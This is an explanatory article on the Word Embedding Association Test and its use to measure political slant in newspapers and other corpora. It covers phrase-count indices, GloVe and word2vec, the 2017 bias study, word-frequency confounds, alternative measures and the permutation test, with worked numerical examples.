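# Word-embedding association tests as a measure of ideological slant in text

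## Word vectors, the implicit association test and the first results

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) is a statistical test for associations between groups of words in a large body of text. A computer learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each word from the words that appear near it. The researcher then takes two groups of words, such as the surnames of politicians from two parties, and measures whether one group's vectors lie closer to those of pleasant words and the other's closer to those of unpleasant words. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the test in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (*Science*, 2017) and used it to look for familiar human biases, including racial and gender stereotypes, in text from the web. Other researchers have since applied it to newspapers, parliamentary debates and encyclopedias to look for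 political slant.

### Slant, and how to count it

Slant here means a consistent tendency of a corpus (the body of text under study) to present one political side, group or idea more favourably than another. The working paper *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) traces the term to S. I. Hayakawa, who used it in 1942 for creating an impression by choosing which facts to include or leave out. The paper's own definition is wider and covers any difference in news content that would, other things equal, raise a reader's support for one side. Neither definition requires a false statement, so fact-checking will not find slant.

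In 2005 Tim Groseclose and Jeffrey Milyo scored 20 news outlets by the think tanks they cited, and placed each think tank politically by which members of Congress cited it. Gentzkow and Shapiro instead counted phrases, such as "death tax" and "estate tax", two names for the American federal tax on the assets of dead people. In Congress in 2005, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. That year the *Washington Post* printed "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", while the more conservative *Washington Times* printed it 1.3 times as often.

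In the published version of *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) built an index of newspaper slant from phrases that one party used more than the other. They took the two- and three-word phrases in the 2005 Congressional Record, dropped those too rare or too common in newspapers to be useful, and kept the 1,000 whose use differed most between the parties on a chi-squared statistic, which grows as two sets of counts depart from equal usage. For each phrase, they estimated how its share of a member's speech changes with the Republican vote in the member's district or state. They then used these estimates to infer, from the phrases in each of 433 daily newspapers, how Republican the newspaper's district would be if it were a member of Congress.

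The index contains real information about slant, but also a lot of noise. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied it to members of Congress, its estimates correlated at 0.61 with the actual vote. The square of that is 37 percent, so if newspapers behave like politicians in this respect, about 63 percent of the variation in measured slant between papers is noise. The index's correlation with readers' ratings of the larger papers was 0.40. The two counting methods can also give opposite results. The 2006 version of the phrase index put the *Wall Street Journal* fairly far to the right, whereas Groseclose and Milyo had estimated that it was the most liberal newspaper in their sample.

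The *Chicago Defender* scored more than 13 standard deviations from the mean on Gentzkow and Shapiro's index, and they dropped the newspaper from their analysis. A large share of its hits came from the phrase "African American", which is a strong sign of a liberal speaker in Congress but reflects the subjects covered in a newspaper with a Black readership. Wihbey, Coleman and colleagues (2017) had the same problem in *Exploring the Ideological Nature of Journalists' Social Networks on Twitter*, when they scored individual journalists with 114 partisan terms. Their method placed David Sanger, who covers national security for the *New York Times*, among the most right-leaning writers in the sample, although by their own account most media observers would not call him particularly partisan. The terms most typical of Republicans in Congress included "state sponsor of terrorism" and "nuclear deal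 with Iran", which a national security reporter can hardly avoid using. Applying a word list made in one setting to text from another risks confusing topic with slant, and the word lists of a WEAT carry the same risk.

A slant score also depends on where zero is set. Gentzkow and Shapiro say that their index compares newspapers with one another, not with a benchmark of unbiased reporting. Lin, Bagrow and Lazer (2011), in *More Voices Than Ever?*, show how much the choice of benchmark matters. They counted how often news outlets and blogs mentioned each member of Congress in the months around the 2010 midterm election. Measured against the make-up of Congress, then roughly 60 percent Democratic, news coverage of senators scored −0.22, a Republican slant. With a fifty-fifty split as the baseline, every score rises by about 0.4, and the same mentions show a Democratic slant. The gap between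 news and blogs is the same under both baselines, so on this measure, at least, comparing two corpora is more reliable than judging the slant of one.

Phrase counting is no longer the state of the art. In *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a large language model on 3,033 articles that expert raters had placed on a scale from very left-wing to very right-wing. They then used it to score about a million articles on politics and public affairs that roughly 100 leading American outlets had published online in 2019. On articles not used in training, the model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the experts' labels. About 70 percent of the variation in slant was between articles from the same outlet. Methods that pool a newspaper's articles into one corpus, such as WEAT, average over this variation.

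### From neighbouring words to vectors

Wihbey and colleagues acknowledge that phrase counts can miss slant, because two writers can use the same neutral term for an issue and frame it in opposite ways. A newspaper could print "estate tax" every time and still surround it with "unfair" and "burden". Word vectors are built from the words that surround a term, so they looked promising for studying slant.

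The vectors in the 2017 study come from a static embedding, a model that gives each word one vector, the same wherever the word occurs. Two such models dominate the WEAT literature. The first is word2vec, which Google released in 2013. It moves a window of a few words along the text and learns by making predictions within it. The skip-gram variant uses the middle word to predict each of its neighbours, while the CBOW variant uses the neighbours to predict the middle word. The vectors start out random, and training shifts them slightly at each step to improve the prediction. Words that often have the same neighbours need to produce similar predictions, so their vectors become similar even if the words never appear in the same sentence.

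Because it works through the text one window at a time, word2vec never draws up a table of how often each pair of words occurs together. *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes this as a failure to use global information about the corpus. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, do the counting first. The procedure, which *Word Embeddings* (2020) lays out, begins with a large table whose entry X(k, l) is the number of times word l appears in the context of word k. Each word then receives two vectors, v for its role as the word in the middle and u for its role as a neighbour, and a constant for each role. Training adjusts all of these until, as nearly as possible,

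v(k) · u(l) + b(k) + c(l) = log X(k, l)

The dot stands for the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching coordinates. The calculation allows larger errors from the target for pairs that occur together only a few times than for common pairs, and it leaves out pairs that never occur together.

The example of ice and steam shows why the model is fitted to logarithms of counts. In one large corpus, the word "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", while the ratio for "gas" was 0.085. "Water", which goes with both, had a ratio of 1.36, and "fashion", which goes with neither, had a ratio of 0.96. Only ratios far from 1 help to tell ice from steam. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so a model fitted to log counts stores each such contrast as a difference between vectors. A researcher studying slant could replace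 "ice" and "steam" with the names of two parties, and "solid" with "corrupt", to compare how closely a text associates each party with corruption. But counting the words within a window ignores grammar, so a sentence denying that a senator is corrupt brings "senator" and "corrupt" together just as an accusation would.

Once the words have vectors, the usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

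cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In an invented example with two dimensions, "rose" is (4, 3), "love" is (3, 4) and "filth" is (−3, 4), all with length 5. The dot product of "rose" and "love" is 12 + 12 = 24, and dividing by the product of their lengths, 25, gives a cosine of 0.96. For "rose" and "filth" the dot product is −12 + 12 = 0, so the cosine is also 0. A fourth word, "wasp", is (−5, 12), with length 13. Its cosine is 33 / 65, or 0.51, with "love" and 63 / 65, or 0.97, with "filth". Doubling the coordinates of "rose" to (8, 6) would change none of its cosines, because the cosine depends only on direction. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which have more dimensions (300 in the 2017 study).

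### From reaction times to angles

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) is a psychological test that infers people's associations from how quickly they sort words. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998) introduced it in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, with flowers and insects as one of the examples. Words appear on a screen one at a time, and the participant presses one of two keys. In one round, flower names share a key with pleasant words, and insect names share the other key with unpleasant words. In another round, flowers and insects trade places, so the participant must use the same key for "wasp" and "love". Most people are slower in this round, and the difference in speed measures how much more strongly they associate flowers than insects with pleasantness. Other versions use first names typical of Black and white Americans, or of men and women. Psychologists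 still argue about how much of the delay reflects an attitude and how much comes from the awkwardness of the second sorting task.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan kept the design and replaced the stopwatch. Where the IAT records how easily two categories share a key, WEAT records how close two lists of words lie in the vector space, by cosine similarity. The flower names and the insect names are the target words, the two sets that the researcher wants to compare. The pleasant and unpleasant words are the attribute words, and they define the contrast. In the toy example "rose" lies much closer to "love" than to "filth", and "wasp" the other way round. WEAT makes this comparison for every flower and every insect, averages over the whole lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, and then sets the flowers as a group against the insects as a group. (The exact formula brings complications of its own.)

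The test compares flowers with insects on how much closer each lies to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones. Flowers could therefore lie closer to unpleasant words and still score as more pleasant than insects, provided that insects leaned further towards the unpleasant. This matters little for flowers and insects but a good deal for two political parties, since a newspaper that is rude about both, and somewhat ruder about one, can produce the same result as a newspaper that admires one and ignores the other.

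### The study of 2017

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in the longer draft of *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, based their main results on GloVe vectors that the makers of GloVe had already trained and published. This left them fewer choices to make and meant that they were testing vectors people were using in real applications. They picked the largest of the four available corpora, a web crawl with 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) and a vocabulary of 2.2 million, because they wanted vectors for fairly uncommon first names.

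They also took the word lists from psychology, using the stimuli of published IAT studies with some of the names deleted. This is a strength of the study, because anyone who makes up lists for a new test can unintentionally keep adjusting them until the expected result appears, and these lists existed before the vectors did. The career test, for instance, uses eight men's names such as John, Paul and Kevin, eight women's names such as Amy, Lisa and Donna, and eight words each for career ("executive", "salary", "office") and family ("home", "wedding", "cousins").

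In the results below, d is the effect size, the difference between the average scores of the two target groups divided by the spread of scores among all the target words. The p-value is the share of possible regroupings of the target words that give a larger difference than the real grouping.

| Target words | Attribute words | Words per target list | Words per attribute list | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
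| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 25 | 25 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Musical instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 25 | 25 | 1.53 | 10⁻⁷ |
| European American / African American names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 32 | 25 | 1.41 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Men's / women's names | Career / family | 8 | 8 | 1.81 | 10⁻³ |
| Maths / arts | Male / female terms | 8 | 8 | 1.06 | 10⁻² |
| Science / arts | Male / female terms | 8 | 8 | 1.24 | 10⁻² |

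In each row, the first target group is associated with the first attribute group, as in the human studies. The p-values are given as orders of magnitude. Gender is a target in the career test and an attribute in the two tests below it, so the division into targets and attributes is partly a matter of convention. A few words from the human studies seem less suited to word vectors. The science list includes "Einstein" and "NASA", and the arts list includes "Shakespeare". A person sorting words takes "Einstein" as a stand-in for science, but in running text it is also a man's surname and often appears near "he" and "his", which are on the list of male terms. This could strengthen the measured association between science and male terms, though "Shakespeare" may offset some of the effect on the arts side.

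Caliskan and colleagues repeated every test with word2vec vectors trained on Google News to see whether the findings depended on GloVe or on the web crawl. All the effects were again large and statistically significant. This is good evidence that the associations are widespread in English text and are not an artifact of one algorithm. It is weaker evidence about the corpora used to study slant, because a single newspaper or a decade of parliamentary debate is far smaller than either collection.

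The draft also reports that earlier pilot work on similar questions, which used raw co-occurrence probabilities instead of word vectors, found substantially weaker results. It attributes the difference to the algorithm, which amplifies the signal by compressing the counts into a few hundred dimensions. This amplification makes the test sensitive, but it also means that an effect size of 1.5 reflects both the text and the training procedure.

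Two practical limits matter more for political text than they did for the flower test. These vectors exist only for single words, so phrases such as "death tax" and "estate tax", which Gentzkow and Shapiro used to good effect, have none. Each spelling also has only one vector, which combines all its uses. Caliskan and colleagues met this problem with "Will", which is both a man's name and an ordinary English word. A researcher studying parties would meet it with "Green", which can be a party, a surname or the ordinary adjective at the start of a sentence.

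Caliskan and colleagues treat only some of their results as prejudice. They call the associations with flowers and insects morally neutral, those with race problematic, and some of those with gender veridical, meaning accurate about the world. For example, the gender associations of occupation words follow the actual share of women in those occupations. Studies of slant face the same ambiguity. A governing party's name may lie close to "scandal" because the newspaper is hostile or because it reported a real scandal.

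The authors also warn that WEAT's p-values and effect sizes do not have the same interpretation as the IAT's, because the "subjects" in their experiments are words and not people. In the maths and arts test, for example, WEAT gives an effect size of 1.06, while the online IAT on which it is based, taken by some 28,000 people, gave 0.82. The IAT figure measures a difference in reaction times relative to the variation among participants. The WEAT figure measures a difference in cosines relative to the variation among 16 words, from "algebra" to "sculpture", so its higher value does not mean that the web is more biased than the people who took the IAT. A corpus yields one set of vectors, as if a single participant had taken the test, and all the variation has to come from the word lists. Similarly, the p-value of 10⁻⁸ for the first names describes 64 names in one set of vectors and does not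 indicate how many of the people who wrote those 840 billion tokens share the association.

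## The association score and the influence of word frequency

The p-values and effect sizes in the 2017 study both start from a score that WEAT gives to each target word on its own. The score of a word w is its mean cosine similarity to the words in list A minus its mean cosine similarity to the words in list B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The test statistic adds up the scores of the X words and subtracts the scores of the Y words:

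s(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

Suppose that a researcher trains vectors on one newspaper and compares two parties, with four words for each (the party's name and three leaders' surnames, say). A real test would use longer attribute lists, but here A has only two pleasant words and B two unpleasant ones. The name of party X has cosines of 0.32 and 0.28 to the pleasant words and 0.22 and 0.18 to the unpleasant ones. The means are 0.30 and 0.20, so its score is 0.10. The same calculation for the other seven words (all the numbers are invented) gives:

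| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party X | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.18 |
| Party Y | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.12 |

The test statistic is 0.18 − (−0.12) = 0.30. It is positive, so party X's words lean further towards the pleasant words than party Y's do, although X's lowest-scoring word is below two of Y's.

The figure of 0.30 has no natural scale because it is a sum, so it depends on the number of words in the lists. Using eight words per party instead of four, with the same spread of scores, would double it to 0.60. Swapping the roles of targets and attributes would also change it. Summing over the pleasant and unpleasant words and averaging over the party words gives 0.15, because each attribute list has two words and each target list has four. The difference between the averages is 0.075 either way.

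### The score as a direction

Since a cosine is the dot product of two vectors scaled to length 1, averaging a word's cosines with a list gives the same result as averaging the list's unit vectors first and then taking one dot product. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, use this to rewrite the score as

s(w, A, B) = u · (m(A) − m(B))

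Here u is the word's vector scaled to length 1, and m(A) and m(B) are the averages of the unit vectors in the two lists. The score therefore measures how far the word points along the direction from the average unpleasant word to the average pleasant word.

In the two-dimensional example with "rose" and "wasp", "love" scaled to length 1 is (0.6, 0.8) and "filth" is (−0.6, 0.8), so the difference between them is (1.2, 0). The second coordinate is the same for both words, so it doesn't affect the score. "Rose" scaled to length 1 is (0.8, 0.6) and scores 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, while "wasp" scores −0.46. A word at (0, 1) scores zero because its cosine with both "love" and "filth" is 0.8. A word at (0, −1) also scores zero, because both cosines are −0.8.

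The score is therefore relative. Party X's name scored 0.10 with mean cosines of 0.30 and 0.20, but means of 0.02 and −0.08 would also give 0.10. In the first case, the newspaper surrounds the party with emotional language of both kinds, slightly more of it pleasant. In the second, the party's name has almost no association with the pleasant words and even less with the unpleasant ones, as might happen if the newspaper covered the party in dry procedural prose. Most readers would call only the first case favourable. The two means are already calculated to get the score, and publishing them next to it would let readers tell the cases apart.

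The rewritten formula also implies that no word can score higher than the length of m(A) − m(B). This maximum depends only on the attribute words and is 1.2 in the toy example. Schröder and colleagues conclude that the raw scores of single words are not comparable between embedding models. If the pleasant and unpleasant words lie close together in one newspaper's vectors (as they must in a space where all vectors point roughly the same way), even the most one-sided word there gets a low score. A party name that scores 0.10 in one newspaper and 0.05 in another may be treated equally well in both. A score of zero is easier to interpret because it always means that the word is equally close, on average, to the two lists.

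### Scores for single words

Sometimes a researcher has only one set of target words, or wants to rank individual politicians. For this purpose Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, the first draft of the 2017 study, define a variant called the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT). It divides the score by the standard deviation of the word's cosines with all the attribute words:

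WEFAT score = (mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B) / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over A and B together

The four cosines for party X's name (0.32, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.18) have a standard deviation of 0.054, and dividing the plain score of 0.10 by this gives a WEFAT score of 1.86. If all four cosines were ten times smaller, the plain score would fall to 0.01 but the WEFAT score would still be 1.86. WEFAT measures how cleanly the word's cosines separate the two attribute lists, so even a very faint association can produce a high score.

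There is no second group of targets to compare with, so the draft tests the scores against an outside fact about each word. Across 50 occupations, the scores for female against male terms correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in the occupation. The draft uses the notation s(w, A, B) for both the plain and the divided score, and later papers use one or the other, so comparing numbers between papers requires knowing which score each one reports.

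WEAT subtracts Y's scores from X's, so any equal shift of all target words towards A cancels out. When words are ranked individually, the shift remains in their scores. Word frequency is one possible cause of such a shift.

### Why frequency enters the score

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, prove that under idealised conditions a perfectly neutral word gets a score of zero only if the attribute words are equally frequent. They work mainly with skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), the usual form of word2vec, which learns to tell a word's real neighbours from words drawn at random. Its vectors implicitly approximate a table with an entry for each pair of words. Up to a constant, each entry is the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often the two words occur together than they would by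 chance. They count a word as unbiased between two attribute words if its entries for the two are equal.

Their Proposition 1 covers the simplest case, with one attribute word, x, in the first list and one, y, in the second. If the vectors reproduce the table exactly, a word with equal entries for x and y also has equal inner products (dot products) with their vectors. But WEAT uses cosines, which divide the inner product by the lengths of both vectors. Earlier theoretical and empirical work had found that the squared length of a word's vector is a linear function of the logarithm of its frequency, so more frequent words have longer vectors. If x and y differ in frequency, the same inner product is divided by different lengths, and the cosines differ.

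For example, suppose a neutral target word has a vector of length 2 and an inner product of 2 with each attribute word. The rarer attribute word has a vector of length 4, and the more frequent one has a vector of length 5. The target word's cosines with them are 2 / (2 × 4) = 0.25 and 2 / (2 × 5) = 0.20, so it scores 0.05 towards the rarer one.

Subtracting Y's scores from X's removes this error only if the error is the same for both. Suppose the word above is the name of a small party, and the more frequent name of a larger party has a vector of length 4 and the same inner products of 2. The larger party's name then has cosines of 0.125 and 0.10, so its score is 0.025. Both names are neutral by construction, but if the rarer attribute word is the pleasant one, the test statistic favours the small party by 0.05 − 0.025 = 0.025.

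The proposition's wording leaves out an exception. If both inner products are zero, both cosines are also zero, whatever the frequencies. If both inner products are negative, the error changes sign and the neutral word leans towards the more frequent attribute word. So even in the ideal case, knowing which list is more frequent is not enough to determine the direction of the error.

The proof's assumptions are also strong. The main one is that the vectors reproduce the co-occurrence table without error, which a few hundred numbers per word cannot do for a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands. The proof also assumes that each word's vector as a neighbour is a fixed multiple of its vector as a middle word, and that the relation between vector length and word frequency is exact. It shows that the score's design does not guarantee neutrality towards frequency, but the size of the error in real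 vectors has to be measured empirically.

Ethayarajh and colleagues think that the problem often goes unnoticed because most gender words have a counterpart of roughly equal frequency, such as "boy" and "girl". Pleasant and unpleasant words may not have one. "Rainbow", for example, has no natural opposite. Studies of slant usually measure whether a party gets good or bad treatment, so they depend on lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, which are the most prone to this problem.

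### An inner product instead of a cosine

As a replacement for WEAT, Ethayarajh and colleagues propose the relational inner product association (RIPA). For one pair of attribute words it is

RIPA(w) = w · (x − y) / |x − y|

RIPA scales the difference between the attribute vectors to length 1, but not the attribute vectors themselves. In the example above, the numerator is 2 − 2 = 0, so the neutral word scores zero whatever the lengths of x and y. With several pairs, the direction is the first principal component of their difference vectors, the direction along which the differences are strongest. Under perfect reconstruction, the RIPA of an SGNS vector is a multiple of log(p(w|x) / p(w|y)), where p(w|x) is the probability of finding w near x. The score can therefore be interpreted in terms of the text, unlike a difference of cosines. The interpretation is less simple for GloVe because the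 formula includes the constants that GloVe learns for each word.

RIPA has no significance test. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that there should not be one, since whether an association is spurious depends on how often the words actually occur together in the corpus, and the vectors alone do not contain that information. They consider WEAT's p-value misleading for the same reason. (They also prove a second proposition, about the effect size in tests with one word per list.)

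RIPA is also difficult to use for political work because it needs ordered pairs such as "man" and "woman", whose differences point in roughly the same direction. A researcher could pair "love" with "hatred" and "honest" with "corrupt", but these differences are probably not parallel, and many words on a standard pleasantness list cannot be paired at all. So RIPA is hardest to use on the lists for which Proposition 1 is most worrying. It has not replaced WEAT. George, Chew and Needell (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, cite the flaws that Ethayarajh and colleagues found but keep WEAT as their main test because it emphasises the association of whole groups over that of single words. They add RIPA as a second measure in an appendix.

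### Scores from shuffled text

In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) directly measured the effect of word frequency on the association score. They trained SGNS and GloVe vectors on the English Wikipedia of April 2021, which has about 1.7 billion tokens. They then computed a plain association score for each of about 222,000 words, using the female and male terms from the 2017 study as attributes. Frequent words leaned male on average in both models, and rare words leaned female in GloVe.

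This pattern could arise because Wikipedia covers more men than women. To test this, Valentini and colleagues made five copies of the corpus with the words in random order. Each word keeps its frequency in a shuffled copy but loses its context, so "nurse" is no more likely to occur near "she" than any other word of the same frequency. A sound measure should find no pattern in these copies, but the average male lean still grew with frequency in both models, and it was large for words with more than about 10,000 occurrences. About 5 percent of the vocabulary, or roughly 12,000 words, is that frequent, and these are the words that most studies use.

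Valentini and colleagues say the effect arises because the attribute words differ in frequency. Even the gender lists are less balanced than Ethayarajh and colleagues assumed. In this corpus "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times, and "man" is nearly twice as frequent as "woman".

The result affects how to read some published findings. In *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022) applied a single-target version of WEAT to published GloVe and fastText vectors (fastText is an extension of word2vec that also uses parts of words). They found that 77 percent of the 1,000 most frequent words were more associated with men than with women, and called this direct evidence of a "masculine default" in everyday English. Some of it may well be, but the most frequent words in the shuffled copies also lean male, and those copies have no masculine default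 beyond the frequency of the male terms. Without the corresponding percentage for shuffled text, it is hard to say how much of the 77 percent reflects the way people write about men.

In a companion paper, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause in the cosine similarities. They drew 500 random pairs of words for each combination of frequencies and averaged their cosine similarities. In vectors trained on shuffled text, frequent words were close to other frequent words, though nothing in the text connected them. The pattern appeared under all 78 combinations of training settings that they tried across SGNS, GloVe and fastText, and also when they replaced the cosine with a measure based on ordinary distance. They argue that in shuffled text every frequent word has much the same broad mixture of neighbours, so its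 vector depends almost entirely on its frequency. A rare word has only a few neighbours, so its vector varies more by chance.

Proposition 1 concerns vector length and predicts that, when inner products are positive, a neutral word will lean towards the rarer attribute word, which here would usually be the female one. In the shuffled text, frequent words lean the other way, towards the more frequent attribute words, because frequency has changed the direction of the vectors. Correcting for length alone will not remove this effect.

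The same paper shows how far the scores can move. Valentini and colleagues used "she" and "he" as single attribute words and randomly dropped sentences containing "he" until it occurred about 1 million, 100,000 and finally 10,000 times, while "she" stayed at roughly 3.5 million. The remaining sentences were a random sample, so "he" still appeared next to the same kinds of words in the same proportions, and the scores of some 4,400 ordinary words should have barely changed.

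The association scores changed a great deal with the relative frequency of the pronouns, most of all in GloVe, where frequent words moved towards the more frequent pronoun and rare words towards the rarer one. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" leaned female more strongly than "hostess" did, and "lioness" leaned male more strongly than "wrestler" did. In fastText, every group of words leaned female once "he" was rare enough. The experiment gave similar results with "african" and "european", and with "rich" and "poor".

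### Name frequency and racial bias on Twitter

These experiments distort a corpus on purpose, but van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in an ordinary social science study, *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*. They used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas to test whether areas whose tweets scored as more anti-Black on WEAT also showed more racial animus by other measures.

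Few areas had enough tweets to train good vectors from scratch. The team therefore trained a shared word2vec model on a sample from all the areas, then trained it further, separately for each area, on 500,000 of that area's tweets. They ran the 2017 test of first names against pleasant and unpleasant words on each area's vectors, repeated the whole procedure five times and averaged the results.

The table gives the standardised coefficient between an area's WEAT score and each outside measure, under four sets of control variables. Asterisks mark coefficients significant at the 5 percent level. The standard controls are poverty, population, population density, education, the rural share and the census division.

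| Controls | Implicit bias (IAT) | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| Standard | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Black share of population | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Relative frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

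In the second row, all five associations are significant after an ordinary set of controls, but three have the wrong sign, since tweets from areas with more racial resentment scored as less anti-Black on WEAT. The last row controls only for how often the Black names in the test occur relative to the white ones, and none of the five associations remains significant.

Van Loon and colleagues explain that positive words are more common in English than negative ones, and that embeddings place words near others of similar frequency. A rare name therefore tends to end up near the unpleasant words, regardless of how people write about those who have it. Black names are rare on Twitter in areas where few Black people live, so WEAT makes those areas look hostile to Black people. They write that the score was "just a noisy proxy" for the rarity of Black names.

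The evidence is strong for most of the table but weaker for segregation, where the coefficient is −0.12 in each of the last three rows and only its significance changes. Controlling for frequency could also remove part of a real effect if prejudice itself led people to mention Black people less often. This is unlikely to be the main explanation for the Twitter results, because the Black share of the population accounts for more than half of the variation in name frequency. It is a more serious possibility for a newspaper, whose editors choose whom to write about.

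### Parties that get unequal coverage

None of these studies tested political parties, so the size of the error in a study of slant is unknown. But the conditions for it exist, because newspapers name the governing party more often than a minor one, and a prime minister more often than a backbencher. Suppose a party wins an election and a newspaper starts to name its leader five times as often. The leader's vector may move towards the vectors of other frequent words. If it does, and the pleasant words on the list are more frequent than the unpleasant ones, the score will rise even if the newspaper's tone has not changed. A researcher who compares the years before and after the election could mistake this rise for more favourable coverage of the new government.

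Unequal coverage can itself be slant, and Lin, Bagrow and Lazer measured it by counting mentions of members of Congress. For gender, Valentini and colleagues also distinguish bias in how often a text mentions men and women, which counting is enough to measure, from bias in how it portrays them. Reporting mention counts separately can at least show readers how unequal they are.

The simplest remedy is to choose words of similar frequency. If the pleasant and unpleasant lists have similar average frequencies, then according to Valentini and colleagues, frequency no longer systematically biases the sign of the score in one direction. Matching the two target lists also helps, because an error that depends on a target word's frequency then affects both parties about equally and cancels in the test statistic. Matching both pairs of lists is safest, but Valentini and colleagues warn that balancing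 every word in a long list at once is hard, and researchers can't control how often a newspaper names a party.

A researcher can also change the corpus before training, by repeating documents that contain the rarer words or dropping sentences that contain the more frequent ones. If one party has 50,000 mentions and the other 2,000, dropping sentences until the counts are equal discards 96 percent of the first party's mentions. Repeating documents keeps all the text but adds no new information about the party with fewer mentions. Van Loon and colleagues recommend either controlling for frequency in the analysis, which works with 214 cities but not with two newspapers, or using embeddings designed to be unaffected by frequency.

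Shuffling is a useful check whichever remedy a study adopts. The researcher trains vectors on a shuffled copy of the newspaper and runs the same test with the same word lists. If the parties in the example still differed by about 0.30, the original result would not be evidence of slant.

Rare names raise a separate problem because their vectors are imprecise. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) presents GloVe-V, which attaches uncertainty intervals to scores from GloVe vectors. Researchers can then keep rare surnames and report how much less precise they make the scores. The intervals do not correct a systematic shift in the scores.

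The most direct way to avoid the distortion is to count how often words appear near each other. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, propose the logarithm of a ratio, log(p(C|A) / p(C|B)), where p(C|A) is the share of the words near A that belong to list C. In their Wikipedia corpus, the value for "nurse", with female and male terms as A and B, is 1.32, which means that "nurse" is 3.7 times as likely to appear near a female term as near a male one.

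In a political case, suppose that "corrupt" accounts for 200 of the million words near party X and 40 of the 100,000 words near party Y. Party X has five times as many mentions of corruption, but the ratio is 0.0002 / 0.0004 = 0.5, so the word is half as likely to appear near X. The standard error of the logarithm is approximately the square root of 1/200 + 1/40, or 0.17, which gives a 95 percent interval for the ratio of about 0.36 to 0.70. (The interval treats every mention as independent, which is generous for a newspaper that may run the same scandal for weeks.)

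On the shuffled Wikipedia, this measure showed no clear dependence on frequency, only a slight male lean at all frequencies. It is also about as good as embeddings at recovering known facts. Its correlation with the share of women in an occupation was 0.69, against 0.71 for both SGNS and GloVe. Its weakness is that it only registers words that occur near each other. A newspaper that writes about a party's "kickbacks" and "sleaze" but never prints "corrupt" near its name would show no association with "corrupt", whereas an embedding could pick one up from the contexts the three words share. Longer word lists partly compensate for this, but in a small corpus many counts will still be close to zero.

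## The permutation test and what its p-value covers

In the invented newspaper, party X's four words score 0.30 higher in total than party Y's. Any eight words divided into two groups of four will show some gap, so the researcher needs to know whether 0.30 is large. WEAT uses a permutation test, which compares the real division of the words with every other possible division.

The researcher pools the eight target words, ignores the party labels and lists every way of calling four of the words "X" and the other four "Y". The next step is to compute the test statistic for each of these splits and count how many are larger than the real one. The p-value is that count divided by the number of splits:

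p = share of equal splits (Xᵢ, Yᵢ) for which s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) > s(X, Y, A, B)

Only the labels move. Each word keeps its vector and its score, so the computer has nothing to retrain.

### Counting the splits

There are 70 ways to choose four words out of eight. The eight scores add up to 0.06, so if the words labelled X sum to S, the others sum to 0.06 − S and the statistic is 2S − 0.06. These are the five highest:

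| Scores of the words labelled X | Sum | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.06, 0.04, 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 0.10, 0.06, 0.04, −0.01 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 0.10, 0.06, 0.04, −0.02 (the real division) | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 0.10, 0.06, 0.03, −0.01 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 0.10, 0.06, 0.03, −0.02 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

Two splits exceed 0.30, which gives a p-value of 2/70, or 0.029. Two more splits, including the real division, equal 0.30, and counting them as well raises the p-value to 4/70, or 0.057. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the result is significant only if the formula uses ">" rather than "≥".

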